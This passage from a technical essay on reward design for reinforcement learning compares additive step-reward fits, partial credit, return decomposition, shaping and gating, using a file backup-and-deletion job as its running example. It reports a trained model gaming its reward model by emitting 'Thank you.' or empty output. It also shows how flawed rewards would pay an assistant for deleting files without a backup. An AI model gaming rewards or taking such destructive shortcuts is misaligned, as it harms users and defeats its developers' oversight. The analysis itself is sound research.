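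With this change, training on step scores alone reached an average accuracy of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers. On one of the benchmarks, it needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, which favors the run on step scores. At update 270, that run's step scores rose sharply while its correct answers became rarer. The model had started writing "Thank you." or nothing at all, because the reward model's score for a step doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum can't correct errors in the individual scores.

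Giving the trainer correct final answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this second failure. Accuracy then averaged 53.3%, but almost all of the gain over either reward alone came from one benchmark, where the model scored 82.5% against 60%. On the other four, it averaged about 46% against 45%. The summed version still collapsed at update 25 when given the same correct answers, which is the best evidence in this experiment that adding the rewards was a large part of the problem.

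### When partial credit helps a model learn

If a model almost never completes a task, it learns almost nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. Many language models train by comparing the rewards for several attempts at the same prompt, and if every attempt gets 0, the rewards don't differ. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts at each of 48 prompts per update, or 768 in all. At a success rate of one in 100,000, that would produce one success about every 130 updates.

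One experiment used programming puzzles in a newly invented language based on the game Manufactoria. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a coloured tape if it contains a particular sequence of colours and reject it otherwise. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts, and training it with an all-or-nothing reward did not improve its performance.

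Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests its program passed. Learning started but levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Partial credit can stall learning like this because a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is the right answer, without checking for the sequence.

Training worked when it started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, less than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate jumped and ended near 100%. Keeping successful programs and showing them to the model again made the jump happen earlier, although learning was slower afterwards.

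Partial credit didn't always lead to a full solution. In a harder family of puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed them all. Practice on easier puzzles sometimes worked instead, but only if they were related to the harder task. Pattern-recognition puzzles prepared the model for the colour-sequence task, but number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty didn't.

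An additive fit couldn't have provided the same initial help, because it uses only the verdict on the whole program, and at the start every verdict was 0.

Partial credit is harder to justify when the model already succeeds sometimes. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer prompts that each came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one from partial credit but could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards generally worked.

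The earlier example with success rates of 90% and 2% suggests why. Suppose training can adjust the log-odds of each requirement separately. The push on a requirement is then its credit times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model currently meets it. With a credit of 0.5 for each, the push is 0.045 for the easy requirement and 0.0098 for the hard one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it is 0.0018 for the easy one and about 0.018 for the hard one. So partial credit pushes almost five times as strongly on the easy requirement as on the hard one, while the all-or-nothing reward pushes about ten times as strongly on the hard one.

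This calculation leaves out the reason training gets stuck. If the requirements were separate, partial credit would eventually improve both. In a real model, common answers that meet only the easy constraint can crowd out rare ones that meet both, as the mediocre output did in the simpler model that Shang and colleagues analysed. The calculation also assumes unlimited attempts. In practice, the training signal from all-or-nothing reward comes entirely from rare successes, and a small batch may contain none.

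That may explain an opposite result that Shang and colleagues report. When one constraint started out far more likely to be met than the other, the model sometimes learned both quickly with partial credit but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. They conclude that starting success rates don't fully determine how easy a constraint is to learn. Their experiment also used fixed, equal credits. An additive fit to all-or-nothing verdicts, refitted on data from the current model, would favour the hard constraint in the same way the all-or-nothing reward does.

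The video-editing experiment provides more evidence for using partial credit only at the start. After seeing what went wrong with fixed turn rewards, Zhao and colleagues ran a version that reduced the weight of the turn rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, then trained on outcomes alone until update 50.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed turn rewards | Turn rewards that fade out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
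| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | not given here | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |

Fixed turn rewards scored about 0.46 on ordering shots, as inferred from the overall averages. The version that faded them out had the best overall score, 0.447. Most of its advantage came from sound and transitions, the longest task, where it scored 45.4% higher than outcome-only training. Fixed turn rewards also beat outcome-only training on that task. On the three shorter tasks, fading the rewards gained at most 10.4% and did slightly worse on two of them.

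Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts contain a greater mix of good and bad turns, which outcome-only training can't tell apart. A judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns as good and 36% as bad on sound-and-transition tasks, compared with 43% to 55% good and 9% to 12% bad on the other tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only 26 sound-and-transition tasks, all from six films. The researchers also chose when to fade out the rewards after seeing when the fixed version began to fail, information that a trainer starting a new task wouldn't have.

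### When unfinished work is worth something

The experiments so far mostly treat partial credit as a way to get the job finished. Some evaluators think unfinished work has value of its own. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, gives credit for partial completion.

They started from an earlier benchmark's rule that gives 0 if any critical requirement fails completely. They found it too harsh for slides. In one task, an agent had to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. It added the right circle but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related diagram. The earlier rule would have given this attempt nothing. Gandhi and colleagues replaced it with

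$$\max\{0,\ \bar s_{\text{crit}}-0.3\,(1-\bar s_{\text{non}})\},$$

where $\bar s_{\text{crit}}$ is the average score on critical requirements and $\bar s_{\text{non}}$ is the average on secondary ones, such as consistent formatting and avoiding unnecessary changes. An attempt that meets half of each gets 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

To check the scores, annotators made two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks and labelled them as no progress, some progress, significant progress or perfect. The rank correlation between the labels and the scores was 0.77. The scores matched the labels for all the attempts with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. This supports the scoring as a measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about whether users want half-finished slides, because annotators had been instructed that some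 progress should score above 0.

The choice of measure affects the results. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, completed 45% of the tasks but had an average score of 57%. People completed 80% and averaged 90%.

Shepard and Salimans gave no partial credit for office workflows. Giving partial credit and withholding it can both be reasonable, depending on the task. Somebody can usually finish a half-edited slide by hand, but a half-finished workflow may leave two systems with conflicting records. The PowerPoint rule would be a poor reward for the backup job. If the job's two critical requirements were making the backup and deleting the original, an assistant that deleted the original without backing it up would score at least 0.2, even if it failed every secondary check.

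## What can replace the plain additive fit, and what does it cost?

The additive fit goes wrong when the effect of a step depends on something that the step's description leaves out. Some remedies give the reward function the missing information. Others combine the steps differently, or train the agent on the verdict without fitting step rewards. All of them have drawbacks, usually that they need more verdicts or more knowledge of the task.

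### Showing the reward function the whole history

When the description of step $t$ is the full history $h_t$, meaning every state and action through step $t$, every verdict $V$ is additive. The last step can have a reward of $V$ and all the others 0.

Many other choices work too. Let $F$ be any function of partial histories that is 0 before the first step and equals the verdict after the last, and set

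$$r(h_t)=F(h_t)-F(h_{t-1}).$$

The rewards then add up to $V$. Every exact solution has this form, since $F(h_t)$ can be the running total of the rewards. A fit on full histories therefore does not determine how to divide credit between steps, but every exact fit gets the episode totals right and so ranks policies correctly.

The drawback is that each partial history needs its own reward. A job with ten required steps, each done or skipped, has 2,046 partial histories, and a job with twenty has over two million. Without further assumptions, the verdict on one complete episode carries no information about any other, so the regression only memorises scores.

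A compact memory avoids this by treating two histories as the same if every way of finishing the episode gives both the same verdict. In the ten-step job, once the agent has skipped a step, the verdict is 0 whatever happens next. The memory therefore needs only the step number and a flag for whether any step has been skipped, which reduces the number of step rewards from 2,046 to 38.

A memory also changes the reward that the regression gives to actions missing from the data. When the assistant never deleted a folder without a backup, the only exact additive fit gave the full reward to doing so. If the memory adds whether a backup exists to the step description, deleting without one becomes a separate step that never occurs in the data. The regression then leaves its reward undetermined, and a ridge penalty sets it to 0. A neural network could still get the reward wrong by treating this step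 like any other deletion.

### Writing the memory by hand

The reward machine, the diagram of stages described earlier, is a memory that somebody designs. For the backup job, the stages could be "no backup", "backup in place", "finished" and "ruined". Deleting in the "no backup" stage moves the job permanently to "ruined", and deleting in the "backup in place" stage moves it to "finished" and earns a reward of 1. All other moves earn 0.

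The rewards match the verdict on every episode, and ordinary learning algorithms apply if the agent also sees the current stage.

To build the machine, someone has to know the task well enough to choose the events and write a program that detects them. If that program counts an empty archive as a backup, it will reward the destruction of files. Early and colleagues point out that developers typically don't know in advance which parts of the history matter, and that methods for learning this from data often rely on events people have specified for each domain. Some machines are also very large. If an agent can answer twelve emails in any order, the machine has to distinguish 4,096 combinations of answered emails, unless the state already shows which ones have replies.

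### Learning the memory from verdicts

Early and colleagues instead learn the memory and the rewards together. In their model,

$$V=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,m_t),\qquad m_t=\delta(m_{t-1},s_t,a_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the memory after step $t$ and $\delta$ is the rule for updating it. Training adjusts $R$, $\delta$ and the initial memory to minimise the squared error in the predicted verdict.

Researchers built three reward models from a recurrent network, which reads an episode one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The first predicts only the total reward, from its final memory, and the researchers then calculate step rewards from how the prediction changes with each step. The second produces a reward at every step from its memory and adds them up. The third does the same but also uses the current state and action directly to calculate each reward, so its memory only has to store the past.

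A network can predict totals well and still assign poor step rewards. On the key-and-treasure task, the version trained only on totals predicted them best, but its error on individual rewards was about ten times that of the version with direct access to the current step. Early and colleagues think this is because it wasn't trained on step rewards.

The agent also needs the memory, so at each step the network updates its memory, calculates the reward and adds the memory to what the agent observes. The hardest test was a lunar lander that had to spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off and hover. Agents trained with the best version learned to hover, while those trained with the other two almost never did. The successful agents outperformed agents that received the true rewards and the true hidden state, possibly because the learned rewards made the task easier to learn.

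Learned memory also tolerated some bad labels. In nearly all the tests where the researchers swapped scores between episodes, they had to swap at least 30% of them before the best version did as badly as an additive network with perfect labels.

This approach can represent any verdict that depends on a small memory, but nothing guarantees that the network will learn the right one. In these experiments, a program supplied every verdict, and the researchers limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that was enough. A developer with human verdicts on a new task would not know how much memory to allow or whether the network had learned to remember the right thing.

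### Paying for changes in the predicted verdict

Another remedy is to predict the final verdict after every step and reward each step by the change in the prediction. Let $F(h_t)$ now be the predicted verdict after $t$ steps, including a prediction $F(h_0)$ before the agent acts. The total reward is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[F(h_t)-F(h_{t-1})\big]=F(h_H)-F(h_0).$$

Each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once in the sum of step rewards, so any error in it cancels. If the final prediction equals the verdict, the sum is the verdict minus the first prediction, which the agent can't influence. This shifts every policy's average by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

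In the backup job, the cautious assistant backs up 90% of the time and deletes 10% of the time. An accurate predictor of its verdicts starts at 0.09, then moves to 0.1 if the assistant backs up or 0 if it doesn't.

| Episode | Reward for first step | Reward for second step | Total | Total under additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Backup only | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
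| Delete only | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| Both steps | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

All three failures now have the same total, 1 below the success. The backup's credit is still only 0.1, because this assistant rarely goes on to delete. Individual credits therefore depend on the data policy, but the differences between episode totals don't. If the predictor's output after a backup were wrongly 0.7, the backup's credit would be 0.61 and the deletion's would be 0.30, so their sum would still be 0.91.

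*RUDDER* bases its return decomposition on these differences. The optimal policies stay the same if every episode keeps its expected total. The paper's proof allows rewards that depend on the past, so it covers non-additive verdicts.

A separate theorem in *RUDDER* concerns learning speed. In the ideal redistribution for a given policy, each step's expected reward is the change in the expected final score. Future rewards then average zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. The theorem assumes that the final score depends only on the last state and action, so the state must record everything earlier that affects the score. In practice, a network can then predict the score from the last state alone and give no credit to the actions that led to that state.

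The method depends on getting the final prediction right. One way to ensure this is to ask the overseer for a verdict on every training episode and make the last reward $V-F(h_{H-1})$. The totals are then exact however bad the predictor is, but this takes a lot of verdicts. The alternative is to trust the predictor on new episodes, where the earlier bound limits the regret to $2e$ if the predictor's final error is at most $e$. However, a predictor can easily be wrong about episodes unlike those in its training data.

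*RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards over a language model's reasoning, stresses that the redistributed rewards must add up to the original return. It notes that several variants of GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares attempts at the same prompt, reweight the reward without meeting this condition and so change which policy is optimal.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell had used the same cancellation in 1999 to add intermediate rewards to a task without changing its solution. In potential-based shaping, a designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds

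$$\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

to the original reward at each step. If future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$, the first term becomes $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})$. The undiscounted additions sum to the final potential minus the initial one, so the optimal policies stay the same as long as every episode ends with a potential of zero.

That last condition is easy to break. Suppose a developer sets the potential to 0.5 once a backup exists and forgets to reset it to zero at the end. An assistant that makes a backup and then stops would keep a reward of 0.5. With the reset, it would lose the 0.5 when the episode ended.

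*RUDDER* criticises shaping because it keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can still be exponentially slow. This objection is fair for a fixed, poorly chosen potential. But if the potential depends on the history and equals the predicted verdict until the episode ends, the shaped rewards are exactly the differences of predictions described above, with $V-F(h_{H-1})$ on the last step.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies shaping to language models. It spreads the reward over an answer using attention, a network's internal weighting of different parts of a text. Unlike most methods of this kind, it doesn't require training a separate predictive model.

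### When the differences become averages

Rewards that depend on history are awkward for an agent that sees only the current state. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, avoid this by averaging the history out. Their method, Diaster, trains a network $G$ to score parts of an episode. The score of the whole episode should match the verdict, and if the episode is cut in two at any point, the scores of the two parts should add up to the verdict. The reward for a step is the average change in score when that step is added,

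$$\hat r^{\pi}(s,a)=E_\pi\big[G(h,s,a)-G(h)\,\big|\,s\big],$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories by which the current policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$.

Lin and colleagues prove that the average total of these rewards under $\pi$ equals $\pi$'s average verdict, up to the error of the fit. They conclude that the goal of training is unchanged, but the theorem applies only to $\pi$, the policy that supplied the histories. To rank other policies correctly, the same rewards must also be right for those policies, and in general they aren't when the verdict isn't a sum over steps.

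The backup job is a counterexample. Suppose the state shows only the step number. With the cautious policy's data, the best fit to the two parts gives the backup a credit of 0.1. The deletion's credit, averaged over whether a backup exists, is 0.9. After averaging, the fitted total is

$$0.1\,x_1+0.9\,x_2-0.09,$$

which is the plain additive fit again. It averages 0.09 under the cautious policy, as the theorem promises, and gives 0.81 to an assistant that always deletes without a backup.

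Averaging also breaks the cancellation, because the second step's reward in a real episode subtracts the average earlier prediction instead of that episode's own. If the network scored every first step 0 but scored whole episodes correctly, the backup would get no credit, whereas the same mistake would be harmless with unaveraged differences.

Lin and colleagues present the cuts as a way to relax the sum assumption. But if the two parts added up exactly at every cut, the verdict would have to be additive, at least where every combination of steps is possible. Any two steps have a cut between them, so exchanging them between episodes couldn't change the combined verdict, and the exchange test would always pass. The paper still assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards when it argues that the learned rewards lead to a nearly optimal policy.

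On simulated movement tasks whose scores were sums, Diaster learned faster than earlier methods in most of seven environments. Training directly on the history-dependent differences worked less well in all four environments where it was tried. Averaging therefore helps an agent without memory, but for non-additive verdicts it seems safer to give the agent a memory, as Early and colleagues did.

### Weights, bags and correlations

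Tang and colleagues, whose tests with squared and peak-weighted scores came up earlier, predict the verdict with a weighted sum:

$$\hat V=\sum_t w_t\,r_t .$$

In CoDeTr, each reward $r_t$ depends on the history up to step $t$, and each weight $w_t$ depends on the whole episode. The weights average 1. They stayed close to 1 when the scores were plain sums, and peaked at the best steps when the scores emphasised those steps. On most of the non-additive tasks, CoDeTr did better than methods that assume a plain sum, and on ordinary sums it did about as well as the best of them.

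Rewards that depend on the full history can represent any verdict, so the weights mainly help the network find a good solution from limited data. When the agent trains, however, CoDeTr calculates each reward from a window of recent steps, without using the rest of the episode. These rewards may not add up to the verdict the network would predict, so the design doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays best.

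In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, by Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), an agent receives one score for each stretch of behaviour, called a bag, and tries to maximise the sum of the scores. The paper states that if the step rewards within each bag add up to its score, the same policies are optimal under the step rewards as under the bag scores, however the scores were produced. Splitting each episode's verdict evenly over its steps meets this condition. Averaging those shares over every episode that contains a given state-action pair, as Gangwani and colleagues do, generally breaks it.

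Their own network computes each step's reward from both earlier and later steps in the bag, so it can represent verdicts that depend on combinations of steps. However, the trainer can't calculate the rewards until the bag is complete, and the totals are only as accurate as the fit. Shorter bags give more frequent feedback but can separate steps that belong together. If one bag contains the backup and the next contains the deletion, a judge who scores the second bag alone can't tell whether the deletion was safe.

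A more complex statistical model doesn't help if its output is still a sum. In *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, Xiao and Yu (2026) criticise earlier methods for treating step rewards as independent. Their model assumes that similar state-action pairs have similar rewards, and it includes the ordinary least-squares loss as a special case. Sharing information between similar steps can make the estimates less noisy, but the agent still trains on a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The model captures correlations between rewards, which are different from the effect of a backup on the value of a later deletion.

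### Making some requirements essential

When a checker can score each requirement separately, a developer can change the rule for combining the scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, observe that a weighted sum lets good performance on extras make up for failure on essentials. They label each criterion essential or additional and multiply the weighted sum by a gate. The gate is 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and 1 otherwise.

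Suppose the backup, the deletion and a written report have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first two are essential. An assistant that deletes without a backup and writes a report gets 0.6 from the sum, but 0 after a gate that zeroes the score when an essential step is missing. Taking the minimum step score, or giving credit for a group of criteria only when all of them hold, also limits how far success on one step can offset failure on another.

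Yu and colleagues trained a model that answers questions about images and tested it on 15 benchmarks. On three training sets, their method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on final answers alone. The gate was one of several changes, so these results don't show how much it contributed.

The gate depends on two judgments that can be wrong. First, somebody has to know which criteria are essential. Here, other language models wrote the criteria, and Yu and colleagues warn that the quality of the criteria could limit the method. Second, the checker has to detect failure, and its false-positive rate was 18.0% on answers written to fool it. A gate also lacks early feedback, as strict verdicts do.

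### Partial credit that keeps the optimum

Partial credit can leave the best policy unchanged if a finished job always earns more than an unfinished one. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reference solution and lists the intermediate results it contains, such as the lemmas in a proof. Each segment of a new attempt earns one point for every listed result it newly reaches. A result also counts as reached once the attempt has reached every listed result that depends on it. An attempt that reaches the goal therefore earns all the points, even if it takes a shortcut that skips the intermediate results.

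The points sum to the number of results reached by the end. This total is at most $n$ and equals $n$ only if the attempt reaches the goal. Fu and colleagues prove that training on points has the same optimal policies as training on the verdict if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

The proviso matters because points can favour an option that never finishes the job. Suppose an agent can either answer eleven of twelve emails for certain or use a batch command that answers all twelve 80% of the time and none otherwise. With a point for each email and one for finishing the job, the first option earns 11 points and the second averages 10.4. Choosing the first gives up an 80% chance of finishing, so the regret is 0.8. Taking back all the points after a failed attempt would turn the scheme into potential-based shaping and remove this problem. But a model that never reached the goal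 would then get no useful signal on average, and providing that signal is the reason for having points.

The method also assumes that progress is permanent. This suits mathematics, where a lemma stays proved, but not file management, where an assistant could make a backup, erase it, and still keep the point for making it.

Fu and colleagues trained a small language model on synthetic maths problems of three lengths. Length is the number of steps on the shortest path from the given facts to the answer. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved.

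| Reward used in training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Judge's score for the logic of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Points helped most on the longer problems. On the shortest ones, training on final answers did slightly better than training on points for each segment. Awarding points requires a reference solution for every problem and a second language model to check which results an attempt has reached.

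The length limit during training also affects the result. If the limit is too low for an attempt to finish, no policy can reach the goal, and the best the model can do is collect points. With a somewhat higher limit, the model may rush to guess the answer. On a set of very hard problems, a model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens outperformed one trained with 8,000 when both had 16,000 at test time. The answers of the model trained with 8,000 had become much shorter during training.

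*CompoWorld*, which puts extra weight on requirements that recent attempts rarely met, also gives the maximum reward only for a finished job. Every weight is positive, so the weighted share of requirements met reaches 1 only when all of them are met. Finishing is therefore optimal if some policy can always finish, but if none can, the reward can favour partial work for the same reason as in the email example.

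The weights can't help with a requirement that no attempt meets, because that requirement adds nothing to any attempt's score. In *CompoWorld*, imitating successful runs produced most of the model's gain. Reinforcement learning then improved the model by an average of 1.2 points across eight benchmarks, though performance on a banking benchmark fell slightly.

### Training on the verdict itself

The most direct remedy is to skip the step rewards and use the policy-gradient identity from the discussion of refitting, which makes no assumption about how the verdict depends on the steps. With unlimited episodes from the current policy, it gives the right direction for any verdict, although small changes can still lead to a local optimum. Its drawback is that the direction estimated from a limited number of episodes is noisy.

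In a job with $n$ required steps, each step is completed independently with probability $p$, and the parameters are the steps' log-odds of completion. One episode's estimate of the gradient for step $i$ is $(x_i-p)V$, where $x_i$ is 1 if that step is completed, $V$ is 1 if all steps are completed, and each is 0 otherwise. The estimate has mean $p^n(1-p)$ and standard deviation of about $p^{n/2}(1-p)$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about $p^{n/2}$. With $p=0.5$, reducing the standard error of the average to the size of the gradient takes about 1,000 episodes for ten steps and about a million for twenty.

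Fu and colleagues prove the same rate for more general patterns of dependence between intermediate results. The ratio is of order $n^{-1/2}$ when the total points are credited to the whole attempt, and at least of order $1/\log n$ when each segment is credited with its own points. Both results require additional technical conditions.

An additive fit is also subject to this noise, because it learns from the same rare successes. Its advantages are that it can reuse old episodes and, when the verdict is a sum, separate the effects of different steps. If the verdict is conjunctive and successes are rare, the fit introduces distortion without greatly reducing the amount of data needed.

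Predictions can reduce the noise without adding bias. From step $t$ onwards, the differences of predictions add up to

$$F(h_H)-F(h_{t-1})=V-F(h_{t-1})$$

if the final prediction equals the verdict. This is the verdict minus a forecast made just before the agent chose its action. Subtracting such a forecast leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a good forecast removes much of the variation caused by earlier steps. If the agent uses the full sum of later rewards, training on differences of predictions is therefore a less noisy form of training on the verdict.

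Algorithms that pass value estimates backwards one step at a time have a different problem when the only reward comes at the end. *RUDDER* proves that the number of updates they need to correct their initial estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. Most of the methods in this section are meant to avoid that delay.

The last table compares the remedies on the backup job, using data or pass rates from the cautious assistant where a method needs them. The second column shows how much more reward an episode gets when the assistant makes a backup before deleting than when it only deletes. This difference is 1 under the owner's verdict.

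| Remedy | Extra reward for backing up first | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain additive fit | 0.10 | Correct totals only if the verdict is a sum | One verdict per episode used in the fit |
| Full history | 1 | Correct totals on episodes in the data | Exponentially many step rewards |
| Reward machine | 1 | Correct totals if the stages and event detectors are right | Somebody must design the machine |
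| Learned memory | 1 if it learns to track backups | None | Varied data, and an agent that can see the memory |
| Differences of predictions | 1 | Same best policy if the final prediction equals the verdict | A verdict on every training episode, or trust in the predictor |
| Averaged differences (Diaster) | 0.10 | Correct average for the current policy only | Repeated refitting as the policy changes |
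| Learned weights (CoDeTr) | Depends on the fit | None | A large model and enough varied data |
| Gate on essential criteria | 1 | No reward if the checker detects an essential failure | A reliable checker and the right list of essentials |
| Progressive points | 1 if only a safe deletion counts | Same best policy if some policy always finishes | A reference solution for each task |
| Weights on rarely met criteria | 0.11 | Same best policy if some policy always finishes | A separate check for each requirement |
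| Verdict alone | 1 | Correct average gradient for any verdict | Many episodes when successes are rare |
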